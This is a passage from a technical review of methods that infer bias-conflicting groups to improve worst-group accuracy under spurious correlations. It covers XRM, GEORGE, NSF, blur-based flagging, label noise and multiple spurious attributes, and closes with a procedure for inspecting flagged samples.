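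2. At every training step, let each twin predict the labels of the samples in the other half. If the twin gives its predicted label a probability $p$ and there are $C$ classes, replace the sample's current label with the predicted one with probability
$$\frac{C}{C-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$
3. Repeat this with several combinations of settings, and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most labels different from the originals.
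4. Compare the predictions of both twins, $f^a$ and $f^b$, with the original label $y$ of every training and validation sample, and compute
$$e(x, y) = \left[\, f^a(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f^b(x) \neq y \,\right].$$

The result is 1 if at least one twin is wrong and 0 if both are right. This value splits each class into two inferred groups.

With two classes, the flip probability is $2p - 1$. A twin that gives both classes equal probability ($p = 0.5$) therefore never changes a label, while a twin with $p = 0.95$ changes it 90% of the time. This keeps flips rare at the start of training, when mistakes are random.

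Suppose twin A has not trained on an image of a waterbird on land and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9. The label then flips to "landbird" with probability 0.8. If it flips, twin B, which has this image in its half, no longer needs to memorize it or learn anything about waterbirds from it, because the new label matches the background. B therefore relies more on backgrounds, which flips more labels in A's half. In the ideal case, all 240 bias-conflicting labels in Waterbirds flip, and the twins end up classifying backgrounds as land or water.

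The draw repeats at every step, so a mistake that persists matters more than one made with high confidence. If a twin stays wrong with $p = 0.6$, the flip probability is 0.2 per step, but the label has an 89% chance of changing within ten steps.

Withholding samples would not be enough without the flips. Ordinary ERM already gets about 60% of new waterbirds on land right, so a list of its held-out mistakes would omit more than half of the worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues removed each component in turn and found both essential. They also tested what the twins learn, using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. The label is the garment, and the digit matches it in 99% of the training images. When they replaced the digit with an average image, the outputs of a model trained with XRM hardly varied, whereas an ERM model's outputs still depended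 partly on the garment.

### Choosing the twins by counting flips

Step 3 lets XRM work without group labels on the validation data. Each flip marks a sample that a twin got wrong without having trained on it, so more flips should mean greater reliance on the spurious attribute. Only labels that end up different from the originals are counted. On Waterbirds, the number of flips correlated strongly with worst-group accuracy after retraining. In a grid of learning rates and penalties on large weights, the setting with the most flips led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and many quite different settings came close.

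The count also rises when the twins are poor classifiers. Pezeshki and colleagues discard settings in which the twins misclassify every sample of some class, but this rule would not exclude twins that make many unsystematic mistakes. A sensible additional check is whether the chosen twins classify most samples of each class correctly.

An XRM implementation should also keep a copy of the original labels. The PyTorch listing in the paper overwrites the training labels as they flip, then passes the overwritten labels to the formula in step 4. The code as printed would miss most of the samples whose labels flipped, because the twins' predictions match the new labels. The validation labels never flip, so they are unaffected.

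### XRM's groups against human annotations

Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO with XRM's groups and with human annotations, and averaged each result over ten runs. With XRM, the inferred groups also replaced the human ones on the validation data, where they served to choose the settings. These are the worst-group test accuracies, measured on the human groups:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, XRM groups | Group DRO, human groups | Share of the gap closed |
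|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 86.5% | 108% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 102% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 76% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 76% |
| MetaShift (images) | 64.2% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 83% |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 69.7% | 10.1% | – |

These are strong results for a method that uses no group labels, although the Waterbirds figure is partly due to a comparison with weak reference results. Using Liu and colleagues' results instead, 88.1% would close 82% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

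The human annotations for Colored MNIST are not really group labels. They record only which of the two environments an image came from. Color is right for most images in both, so group DRO has little reason to abandon it. XRM's average over all seven datasets is eight points above that of the human annotations, but Colored MNIST accounts for the whole difference. Without it, XRM averages 79.5% and the human annotations 80.1%. (The seventh dataset, ImageNetBG, has no gap to close.)

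XRM's groups worked less well with simpler retraining methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded samples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human-annotated ones. On CivilComments, the accuracies were 44.6% and 71.1%, respectively.

Among methods without group labels, BAM comes closest to XRM. It gives each sample an extra adjustable term so that the reference model can learn the bias more quickly. Its worst-group accuracy averages 79.8% on the first four datasets in the table, compared with 80.4% for XRM. Pezeshki and colleagues call JTT, at 58.9%, the second-best such method, but their table lists BAM's higher result. XRM is much faster than *learning to split*, which searches for the split of the data with the largest held-out error. On the same type of processor, one run on Waterbirds took ten minutes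 for XRM and about 20 hours for learning to split. Each XRM run takes about as much compute as ordinary training, but the published procedure tries ten combinations of settings.

On every image benchmark in the table except Colored MNIST, the twins were frozen pretrained ResNet-50s with one trainable layer on top. Freezing already limits the model, so these results do not show how well XRM's signal remains reliable when a whole image network can memorize its half of the training data.

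XRM always produces two environments, even if the data come from more sources. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. After retraining with CORAL, which aligns the features of different environments, accuracy in the worst test style was 77.3% with XRM's environments and 77.7% with the true styles. CORAL with random environments got 71.6%, and ERM got 72.6%. XRM's split matched the styles quite well for houses but not at all for dogs, so it can be useful without recovering the categories a person would choose. Two environments worked less well on DomainNet, which has six styles and 345 classes. There, XRM achieved only 41% of the gain in average accuracy that the true styles gave.

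### When the easy feature is the right one

XRM assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. The versions differ in whether shape or color is the core feature and in which of the two is the better predictor in training (85% against 75%).

| Core feature | Better predictor in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Core feature alone |
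|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Color | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Color | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Color | Color | 85% | 57% | 85% |

On Colored MNIST, XRM helps whenever shape is the core feature, even if shape predicts the labels better than color does. EIIL failed when shape was the better predictor because its reference model had learned shape. XRM's label flips strengthen whichever feature the twins learn most readily, which can be color even when shape is more predictive. For the same reason, XRM is harmful when color is the core feature.

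The sizes of the losses are puzzling. If color is the better predictor, the pooled training data are equivalent whether color or shape is the core feature, so XRM should produce a similar classifier in both cases. A classifier that scores 71% by following shape when shape is the core feature should score only about 15% when color is the core feature, close to the 17.8% that Lin and colleagues report for EIIL. XRM's 57% suggests that something besides the pooled training data differed, perhaps the choice of settings. It is safer to conclude only that XRM fails when the core feature is the easy one, without assuming that the failure is mild.

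### Clusters in the features of a trained model

Even when a network's loss is near zero and its outputs are right, its internal features can vary within a class. Two correctly classified landbirds can have quite different features if one is in a forest and the other on a lake. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses these differences. GEORGE trains a network on the class labels, extracts the internal features of every training sample, clusters them separately within each class and retrains with group DRO on the clusters. Sohoni and colleagues designed it for *hidden stratification*, in which a class contains unlabeled subclasses and the model performs much worse on some of them, such as bias-conflicting groups.

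GEORGE doesn't depend on mistakes, so it can in principle divide a class that the network classifies perfectly. It also doesn't have to determine which cluster is bias-conflicting, since group DRO gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss. The disadvantage is that clusters follow the largest differences in the features, whatever causes them. On Waterbirds, the cause may well be the background. Fazla and Hashemi give examples of images that match mainly by background, both from CLIP and from a ResNet-50 trained on the dataset. In another dataset, the clusters might follow species, pose or lighting.

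Training can also remove the differences that GEORGE needs, since predicting the class labels doesn't require the features to preserve them. On CelebA, the trained network's features separated the groups poorly, and Sohoni and colleagues got better clusters from the features of BiT, a network pretrained on a large image collection. But another network's features may not reflect what the original model relies on, so the clusters may be less specific to that model's biases.

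### Distance to the class centroids

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the other class to decide which differences matter. Their method, NSF (for "neutralizing spurious features"), computes the average feature vector of each class, called its centroid. With $C_y$ as the centroid of a sample's own class and $C_q$ as the nearest centroid of another class, the relative distance is

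$$d(x) = \|x - C_y\|^2 - \|x - C_q\|^2.$$

If $d(x)$ is positive, the sample is closer to another class's centroid than to its own, and NSF counts it as bias-conflicting. The rule therefore flags the samples that a nearest-centroid classifier gets wrong. This classifier uses only one average per class, so it cannot memorize individual samples as the network can.

The theorem behind the rule assumes two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$, and feature vectors of the form $x = [Ba,\, y,\, \delta]$. The core feature is $y$ itself. The spurious attribute $a = \pm 1$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$, $B$ is its strength relative to the core feature, and $\delta$ is random noise. The centroid of class $y$ is then $[(2\rho - 1)By,\, y,\, 0]$. Substituting this into the definition gives

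$$d(x) = -4\left(1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\, a y\right).$$

The noise cancels because both centroids are zero in the noise dimensions. For a bias-aligned sample, $ay = 1$ and $d$ is always negative. For a bias-conflicting sample, $ay = -1$ and $d$ is positive if

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1,$$

which is equivalent to the condition that Li, Liu and colleagues state. When it holds, the sign of $d$ separates the two groups without error. If the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, $B$ has to exceed only 1.05. At 75% the threshold rises to 1.41, and at 55% to 3.16. A weaker attribute produces no flags in this model, and NSF leaves classes without flagged samples out of its correction.

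Clustering can need a much stronger attribute. In the same model, with $\rho = 0.95$, the difference between the groups accounts for a variance of only $0.19B^2$ within each class, because bias-conflicting samples are rare. Splitting a class in half along a noise dimension accounts for a variance of 0.64. K-means with two clusters would therefore tend to split along noise unless $B$ exceeded about 1.8. The centroid rule avoids this because noise does not distinguish the classes, so it has no effect on $d$.

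NSF then averages the centers of the flagged and unflagged groups in each class, with equal weight. This estimates where the class would be centered if the spurious attribute were unrelated to the label. It rescales the features to bring each sample closer to the estimate and retrains the last layer with equal numbers from both groups. Li, Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | NSF | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
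|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 99% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% | 89% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 52% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% | 175% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 90% |

Once the network is trained and its features extracted, the correction takes seconds. On CheXpert, it lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy still rose, from 90.6% to 92.4%, when the roles were reversed so that gender was the label and hair color the spurious attribute. This is some evidence that NSF does not depend on one particular attribute being spurious.

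The comparison with other methods is less reliable. The paper lists JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds as achieved without group labels, but Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a group-labeled validation set. Pezeshki and colleagues report 71.2% for JTT without those labels.

The theorem may not explain the result on Waterbirds either. Li, Liu and colleagues learned the correction from features of the validation set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between backgrounds, so $\rho = 0.5$. This makes $(2\rho - 1)B^2$ zero, and the condition fails no matter how strong the background is. The groups seem to contain useful information, because replacing them with random samples lowered worst-group accuracy to 74.0%. The real features must therefore differ from the theorem's model, perhaps because the trained network mixes bird and background in the same features.

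The network never trained on the validation images, so how it handles them reflects the rule it learned, as with XRM's held-out samples. The centroid rule could miss bias-conflicting samples in the training images, because memorization may have moved them closer to their own class.

The theorem assumes that the core feature always agrees with the label. This rules out Lin and colleagues' counterexample, so the limit they proved still holds. On MCOLOR, where color is the core feature but sometimes disagrees with the label, NSF would probably flag images for their color if the network relied mainly on color.

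### Fragility under blur

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for memorization in the training images themselves. The idea is that a network classifies bias-aligned samples by a rule that applies to thousands of images, but fits each bias-conflicting one through details specific to that image. A moderate change to the input should therefore alter the prediction more often for bias-conflicting samples. With $f$ as the fully trained network and $T$ as the change, the signal is

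$$s_i = \left[\, f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i) \,\right].$$

Kumar blurs each Waterbirds image with a Gaussian filter 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image's width, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. Flagging takes two passes through the network per image and no further training. Kumar then retrains from the original pretrained weights, drawing equally often from the flagged and unflagged images of each class. The number of flagged images per group can be calculated from the published rates.

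| Group | Flagged | Test accuracy, ERM | After retraining | With true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 256 of 3,498 (7.3%) | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 130 of 184 (70.7%) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 39 of 56 (69.6%) | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 37 of 1,057 (3.5%) | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The method flags 462 images, of which 169 are bias-conflicting, giving 70% recall and 37% precision. JTT's published error set has lower recall but higher precision. Blurring also finds the two bias-conflicting groups at almost the same rate, while JTT does not. Retraining closes 82% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and training with the true groups.

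The false alarms seem to hurt retraining for landbirds, although Kumar considers them harmless because giving a bias-aligned image more weight does little damage. Two thirds of the flagged landbirds are on land, so much of the extra weight goes to images that reinforce the correlation. Landbirds on water make up only 18% of the landbirds drawn in retraining, but would make up about half with the same recall and no false alarms. Among waterbirds, about half of the flagged images are bias-conflicting. Consistent with this difference, retraining achieved 82% of the possible gain for waterbirds on land, but only 27% for landbirds on water.

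The evidence is preliminary. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and did not compare the method with others under matched conditions. Kumar also did not vary the width of the blur. The method needs no cutoff on a score, but the strength of the blur acts as one, since a stronger blur would presumably change more predictions. Kumar reports the filter's width but not its standard deviation, which also affects the strength. The claim that the signal appears only in fully trained networks rests on preliminary experiments.

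### What the choice of blur assumes

Blurring removes feathers, beaks and feet from a picture but leaves a green forest or a blue lake recognizable, so it could separate the groups on Waterbirds without any memorization. Suppose the bird contributes $c > 0$ to the network's evidence for the correct label, and the background adds $s > 0$ if the sample is bias-aligned or subtracts $s$ if it is bias-conflicting. Blurring multiplies $c$ by some $\kappa < 1$ and leaves $s$ unchanged.

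- For a bias-aligned sample, the evidence falls from $c + s$ to $\kappa c + s$. It stays positive, so the prediction does not change.
- For a bias-conflicting sample, the evidence falls from $c - s$ to $\kappa c - s$. The prediction changes whenever $\kappa c < s < c$.

This produces the same pattern as Kumar's results, although the network in the example has learned a real feature of the birds and memorized nothing. Blurring held-out images would help tell the two explanations apart. If predictions change at a similar rate for bias-conflicting test images that the network originally classifies correctly, memorization is not needed to explain the signal, because the network never trained on those images. Another test would be to remove color while preserving detail.

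If the spurious attribute is fine detail and the core feature is coarse, the blur multiplies $s$ by $\kappa$ instead. The evidence for a bias-conflicting sample rises from $c - s$ to $c - \kappa s$, so its prediction stays correct. Predictions change only for bias-aligned samples whose core feature is too weak to classify them without the attribute. Thin watermark text or a small metal token on an X-ray could easily cause this. Choosing blur therefore means guessing that the core feature lies in fine detail and the spurious attribute does not. That guess is outside information of the kind Lin and colleagues proved necessary, and practitioners should be able to defend it for their dataset.

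### The signals compared

The table covers signals from limited models, from the order of learning, and from held-out samples or fully trained models. The compute listed is for detection without the final retraining, except for LfF, which does both at once.

| Signal | What it needs | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limited models* | | | |
| Mistakes after brief training (JTT) | A stopping point, chosen with validation group labels in the published results | One short training run per setting | The model has learned the attribute but little of the core feature |
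| High loss under an exaggerated bias (LfF) | A value for $q$, and a cutoff if a list is wanted | A second network trained alongside the first | The attribute is easier to learn than the core feature |
| Split that most violates invariance (EIIL) | A reference model, often only partly trained | One training run plus a search over assignments | The attribute dominates the reference model |
| *Order of learning* | | | |
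| Clusters of early outputs (SPARE) | An epoch, chosen with validation group labels in the published results | A few epochs, then seconds of clustering | Early differences within a class come from the attribute, and the smaller cluster is bias-conflicting |
| Clusters of loss histories (TAB) | Every sample's loss at every epoch | One full training run | The network learns the groups at different times, and the smaller cluster is bias-conflicting |
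| *Held-out samples or finished models* | | | |
| Held-out mistakes with label flips (XRM) | Class labels and several settings to compare | About one ordinary training run per setting, ten in the published procedure | The attribute is easier to learn, and more flips mean more bias |
| Feature clusters (GEORGE) | Internal features of a trained model | Feature extraction and clustering | The attribute causes the largest differences within a class |
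| Distance to class centroids (NSF) | Features of a trained model, preferably on held-out samples | Seconds after feature extraction | The attribute is strong enough, and the core feature always agrees with the label |
| Changed predictions under blur | A trained model and a suitable way to alter the input | Two passes per sample | The alteration weakens the core feature and spares the attribute |

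## Check whether flagged samples are bias-conflicting, mislabelled or merely hard

Nearly all the signals in the last three sections are some measure of how hard a sample is for a model. A misleading background makes an image hard, but so does a wrong label or an unusual bird. The table shows four images labeled "waterbird" and the loss each would have under two hypothetical models.

| Image labeled "waterbird" | Loss from the background alone | Loss from the bird alone |
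|---|---|---|
| Clear waterbird on water | low | low |
| Clear waterbird on land | high | low |
| Unusual waterbird on water | low | high |
| Landbird on land with the wrong label | high | high |

In practice, a reference model uses some mixture of bird and background, and its loss is a single number, so a clear waterbird on land, an unusual bird and a mislabelled image can all have the same loss. Upweighting is right for the clear waterbird on land, but it does little for the unusual bird and trains the model on an error when the image is mislabelled.

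### Wrong labels

Suppose that a random 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labelled "waterbird", alongside only 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A reference model that relied on the background would misclassify both groups, so only 13% of the flagged images in that class would be bias-conflicting. The two groups would be equally large at a noise rate of 1.6%. Across both classes, precision at 10% noise would be 32%, which matches the formula from Garg and colleagues when the noise rate replaces $\epsilon$.

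Wrong labels do more damage than other false alarms because retraining multiplies them. If a share $\eta$ of a bias-aligned group has wrong labels and each of those samples counts $\lambda$ times, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones when

$$\lambda\eta > 1 - \eta, \quad \text{or} \quad \eta > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the share of landbirds on land that are mislabelled and upweighted exceeds a threshold, a model that recognized landbirds on land perfectly would minimize its training loss by calling them waterbirds. With JTT's published settings, the threshold is 1% on Waterbirds, 2% on CelebA and 14% on the text datasets. Waterbirds can tolerate an upweighting factor of $\lambda = 100$ because its largest group has fewer label errors than that (JTT flagged only 4 of the 3,498 landbirds on land), but the same setting could be disastrous on noisier data.

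An early remedy was to filter the error set before upweighting it. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, measure how far each sample's internal features $x$ lie from the mean $\mu_y$ of its class, scaled by the class covariance $\Sigma_y$:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (x - \mu_y)}.$$

They convert this distance to a p-value and drop outliers from JTT's error set. (The printed rule has its inequality reversed. A large distance gives a small p-value, so the outliers are the samples with p-values below 0.001.) They tested the method on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. In FEVER, negation words accompany the label "refutes".

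| | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

The filter finds label errors, but at least three quarters of the outliers checked had correct labels. In samples of 100, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi counted 24 annotation errors among FEVER's outliers and 1 among its other examples. On MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. Bias-conflicting samples can also be outliers, because they are rare in their class. On FEVER, most outliers came from the class that contains the worst group, and that group's accuracy did not improve. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy improved although the filter removed almost nothing from that group, so the gain must have come from cleaner labels in another class.

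A model's confidence might also separate mislabelled samples from bias-conflicting ones. When a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, the bird and background agree, so the model should confidently predict landbird, contradicting the label. When a correctly labelled waterbird is on land, they disagree, so the model should be less certain. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) proposes using uncertainty to tell the two apart. This could work only with a model that uses both bird and background, because a deliberately biased model like LfF's would be confident in both cases.

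*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from label noise by flipping training labels at random. AFR gives more weight to high-loss samples and refits the last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each sample with its nearest neighbors. POTER is the paper's own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

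| Method | Waterbirds, 0% noise | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Group DRO is vulnerable to mislabelled samples even when it has the true group labels, because it concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and wrong class labels raise the loss. Identifying groups more accurately would therefore not solve the problem on its own.

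POTER sets training weights without using the loss. It takes bias-conflicting images from a group-labeled validation set as a reference and finds how to move the training data onto them with the smallest total squared distance between pretrained features. For each training sample, $f_i^*$ measures how much this total would rise if the sample had more weight. The sample's training weight is proportional to $\exp(-f_i^*/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. POTER matches samples only to references with the same label, so it compares a landbird on land labeled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. They share a background, so POTER can give the mislabeled image a low weight only if the features also represent the bird well. The results suggest that they do on these datasets, but features that mainly reflect backgrounds would presumably fail.

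Noise confined to the minority groups is harder to correct. As it rose from 10% to 60% on Waterbirds, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels in those groups are wrong, so neighbors from the same group vote for the wrong label. POTER still reached 78.3%, but it needs someone to supply clean validation labels.

### Hard core features

Researchers who select small training subsets, called *coresets*, often rank samples by difficulty. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training. Like other scores based on the loss, it mostly reflects the spurious attribute. When Fazla and Hashemi removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds, the EL2N scores of their example images changed considerably. A common bird on an unusual background can therefore get a higher score than an unusual bird on a common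 background.

They also trained models on 10% of the data, selected in different ways. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Selected 10% | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random, groups balanced | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
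| Two-part score | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Choosing the hardest samples works far better than random selection on the first two datasets and far worse on the other two. Waterbirds is a favorable case because 10% of it is 480 images, twice the number of bias-conflicting ones, so even a perfect ranking would select equal numbers of bias-conflicting and bias-aligned images. On other datasets, the hardest 10% might contain too many samples with unclear core features, or so many bias-conflicting ones that the correlation reverses. We can't tell from the accuracies which explanation is right. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets and likewise found that worst-group accuracy varied widely between subsets with similar average accuracy.

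The two-part score averages the losses of two networks over training. The first network, $f_s$, is the deliberately biased one described earlier. The second, $f_c$, trains with $f_s$ frozen and $\log f_s(x)$ added to its output, which leaves it to learn mainly what the biased model has missed. Each score uses the loss of one network alone:

$$S_s(x) = \frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} \ell\big(y, f_s^{(t)}(x)\big), \qquad S_c(x) = \frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \ell\big(y, f_c^{(t)}(x)\big).$$

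$S_s$ is meant to measure how difficult the attribute is, and $S_c$ how difficult the core feature is, like the two loss columns in this section's first table. A sample with high $S_s$ and low $S_c$ is a good candidate for upweighting, while one that is high on both needs a person to check its label.

The attribute can still affect $S_c$ indirectly, because the predictions of $f_s$ influence which samples $f_c$ learns most from. To check the separation, Fazla and Hashemi compared $S_c$ with scores from a model trained on birds without backgrounds, and found a cosine similarity of 0.918 for the 100 images with the highest $S_c$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated lists of positive numbers can also have high cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated lists spread evenly between 1 and 3 would score about 0.92.

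### Weak correlations

A spurious attribute can harm a model even when there are no bias-conflicting samples to find. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. Adding a few men with eyeglasses to the training set made the model much less accurate on women with eyeglasses. The training set contained no such women, so there were none to flag or upweight.

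The men without eyeglasses are not a useful substitute. With equal numbers of men and women, 47% of the people without eyeglasses are men, so the absence of eyeglasses hardly misleads the model. The theory behind SPARE also predicts a weak signal, since a feature's early contribution to the output is proportional to how often it occurs. Mulchandani and Kim found that a heavily regularized reference model, like JTT's, could not separate men with eyeglasses from men without them, even when half of the men wore eyeglasses.

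To find out which samples teach the model the attribute, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train a network on the ordinary images and record each one's error early in training. With no strong spurious attribute present, this error measures the difficulty of the core feature.
2. Draw a line through 100 images of one class, choosing either the easiest images or the hardest, and train a new network.
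3. Draw the same line on test images of another class, and count how many the network assigns to the first class.

The network hardly used the line when it was on the 100 easiest images, but relied on it heavily when it was on the 100 hardest, although these were only 2% of the class. The gradient helps explain the difference. If the core feature already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that label's output is 0.01. If the core feature gives it 0.30, the gradient is 0.70, so the sample pushes the network 70 times as hard to use the line.

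The remedy, removing a small part of the training data that contains these samples, doesn't require knowing who wears eyeglasses. According to a university press release by Shipman (2025), the researchers say removal has no significant adverse effects. Removal still needs testing on each dataset, since hard samples may be the only examples of a rare but genuine form of the core feature.

JTT does the opposite and repeats hard samples. On Waterbirds, this weakens the correlation because the hardest images mostly lack their class's usual background. The harmful images in the eyeglasses example have the attribute, so repeating them would strengthen the correlation. Fazla and Hashemi combine the two approaches. They keep the high-loss cluster and, when selecting a larger share of the data, drop the bias-aligned samples whose core features are hardest.

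### Several spurious attributes at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that methods that reduced a model's reliance on one UrbanCars attribute often increased its reliance on the other. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues report the following gaps, in points relative to average accuracy, for groups inferred after one or two epochs, except for the ERM row, which comes from Li, Evtimov and colleagues.

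| Method | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, epoch 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, epoch 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

One extra epoch changed which attribute JTT and EIIL corrected. Both methods still narrowed the largest gap, so checking only the worst group would miss the damage in other groups.

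SPARE's reported gap of −8.9 points may be too favourable. The same paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% and an average of 96.6% for SPARE, which imply a gap of 19.7 points under the paper's own definition. For JTT and EIIL, the reported gaps match the accuracies. SPARE has by far the smallest gap whichever figure is used.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues attribute the problem to inferred groups that are too small. Each UrbanCars class has 4,000 training images, and the background conflicts with the class in 200 of them. The co-occurring object still matches the class in 190 of those 200, so upweighting them also repeats the object correlation. If a detector finds all 200, each must count 19 times to balance the 3,800 images with matching backgrounds. If it finds only 50, each of those must count 73 times. Most of the evidence against relying on the background then comes from a few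 images, which the network can fit by using the object or by memorizing them.

Perfect detection of one attribute would not be enough either. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyzes a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence, equal to $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ for an attribute that matches the label with probability $\rho$. For both attributes in UrbanCars this is $\log 19 = 2.94$. With $s$ as the evidence from the core feature, the total evidence for the correct label is:

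| Group | Both attributes in use | Background neutralized |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | $s + 5.89$ | $s + 2.94$ |
| Only background conflicts | $s$ | $s + 2.94$ |
| Only object conflicts | $s$ | $s - 2.94$ |
| Both conflict | $s - 5.89$ | $s - 2.94$ |

The model classifies a group correctly when the total is positive. It initially classified cars with only a conflicting object correctly because the matching background canceled the object's influence. Without the background's influence, it misclassifies them if $s$ is 2.94 or less. The worst group still improves, consistent with the paper's proof that it cannot get worse in this model.

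The effect is milder in real photographs. The paper adds a watermark to Waterbirds images that matches the label 90% of the time. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, and neutralizing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralized, 85.8% with the watermark neutralized, and 98.2% with both neutralized.

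Repeating the detection after retraining can reveal an attribute that a stronger one had hidden. In one run of *Peel, Don't Whack*, detection found the watermark only in the second round. Counting changed predictions is a poor way to decide when to stop repeating it. When eight attributes all predicted the label, altering one rarely changed the model's prediction because the others outweighed it, and a test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs. A test based on changes in the model's confidence found all eight.

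### No bias to find

Many detectors flag samples whether or not the data is biased. XRM and TAB always divide each class in two, and JTT flags every sample its reference model misclassifies. On unbiased data, the flagged samples will be hard, mislabeled or from a rare class. Retraining on them can lower average accuracy, as it did with both TAB and JTT on the 200-species bird dataset.

Follow-up tests produce false alarms too. *Peel, Don't Whack* tests a suspected attribute by editing it and checking whether the model's confidence changes more than it does after a harmless edit, such as a small change of color. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, and 9 of 28 attributes in models that no longer relied on them. The suspect images had been chosen for their extreme confidence, which any large edit tends to change. Using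 the placebo edits for comparison, instead of small harmless edits, reduced both counts to zero and kept the genuine first-round findings. This comparison was adopted only after the false alarms were found, so it still needs a test on new data.

Two controls work without such edits. One is to add a small artificial mark to randomly chosen training images, regardless of label, and compare how often the detector flags marked and unmarked images. The difference in flag rates between images with and without a suspected attribute should be clearly larger. The other is to retrain with random samples in place of the flagged ones, keeping the same number from each class. If the results are equally good, the detector contributed nothing beyond the class counts. NSF passed a similar test on Waterbirds.

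### Inspecting a flagged set

1. Compare the flagged set with the class counts, to see whether the detector has mainly found a rare class.
2. Draw about 100 flagged and 100 unflagged samples from each class and shuffle them together. Ask a reviewer who doesn't know which are which whether the label is right, whether the core feature is clear, and what else is unusual. Captions can help with the last question. An error rate of 24% in 100 samples is uncertain by about eight points either way.
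3. Correct or remove the wrong labels. Estimate how many remain in the rest of the flagged set, work out their share $\eta$ of the bias-aligned samples, and keep $\lambda$ well below $(1-\eta)/\eta$.
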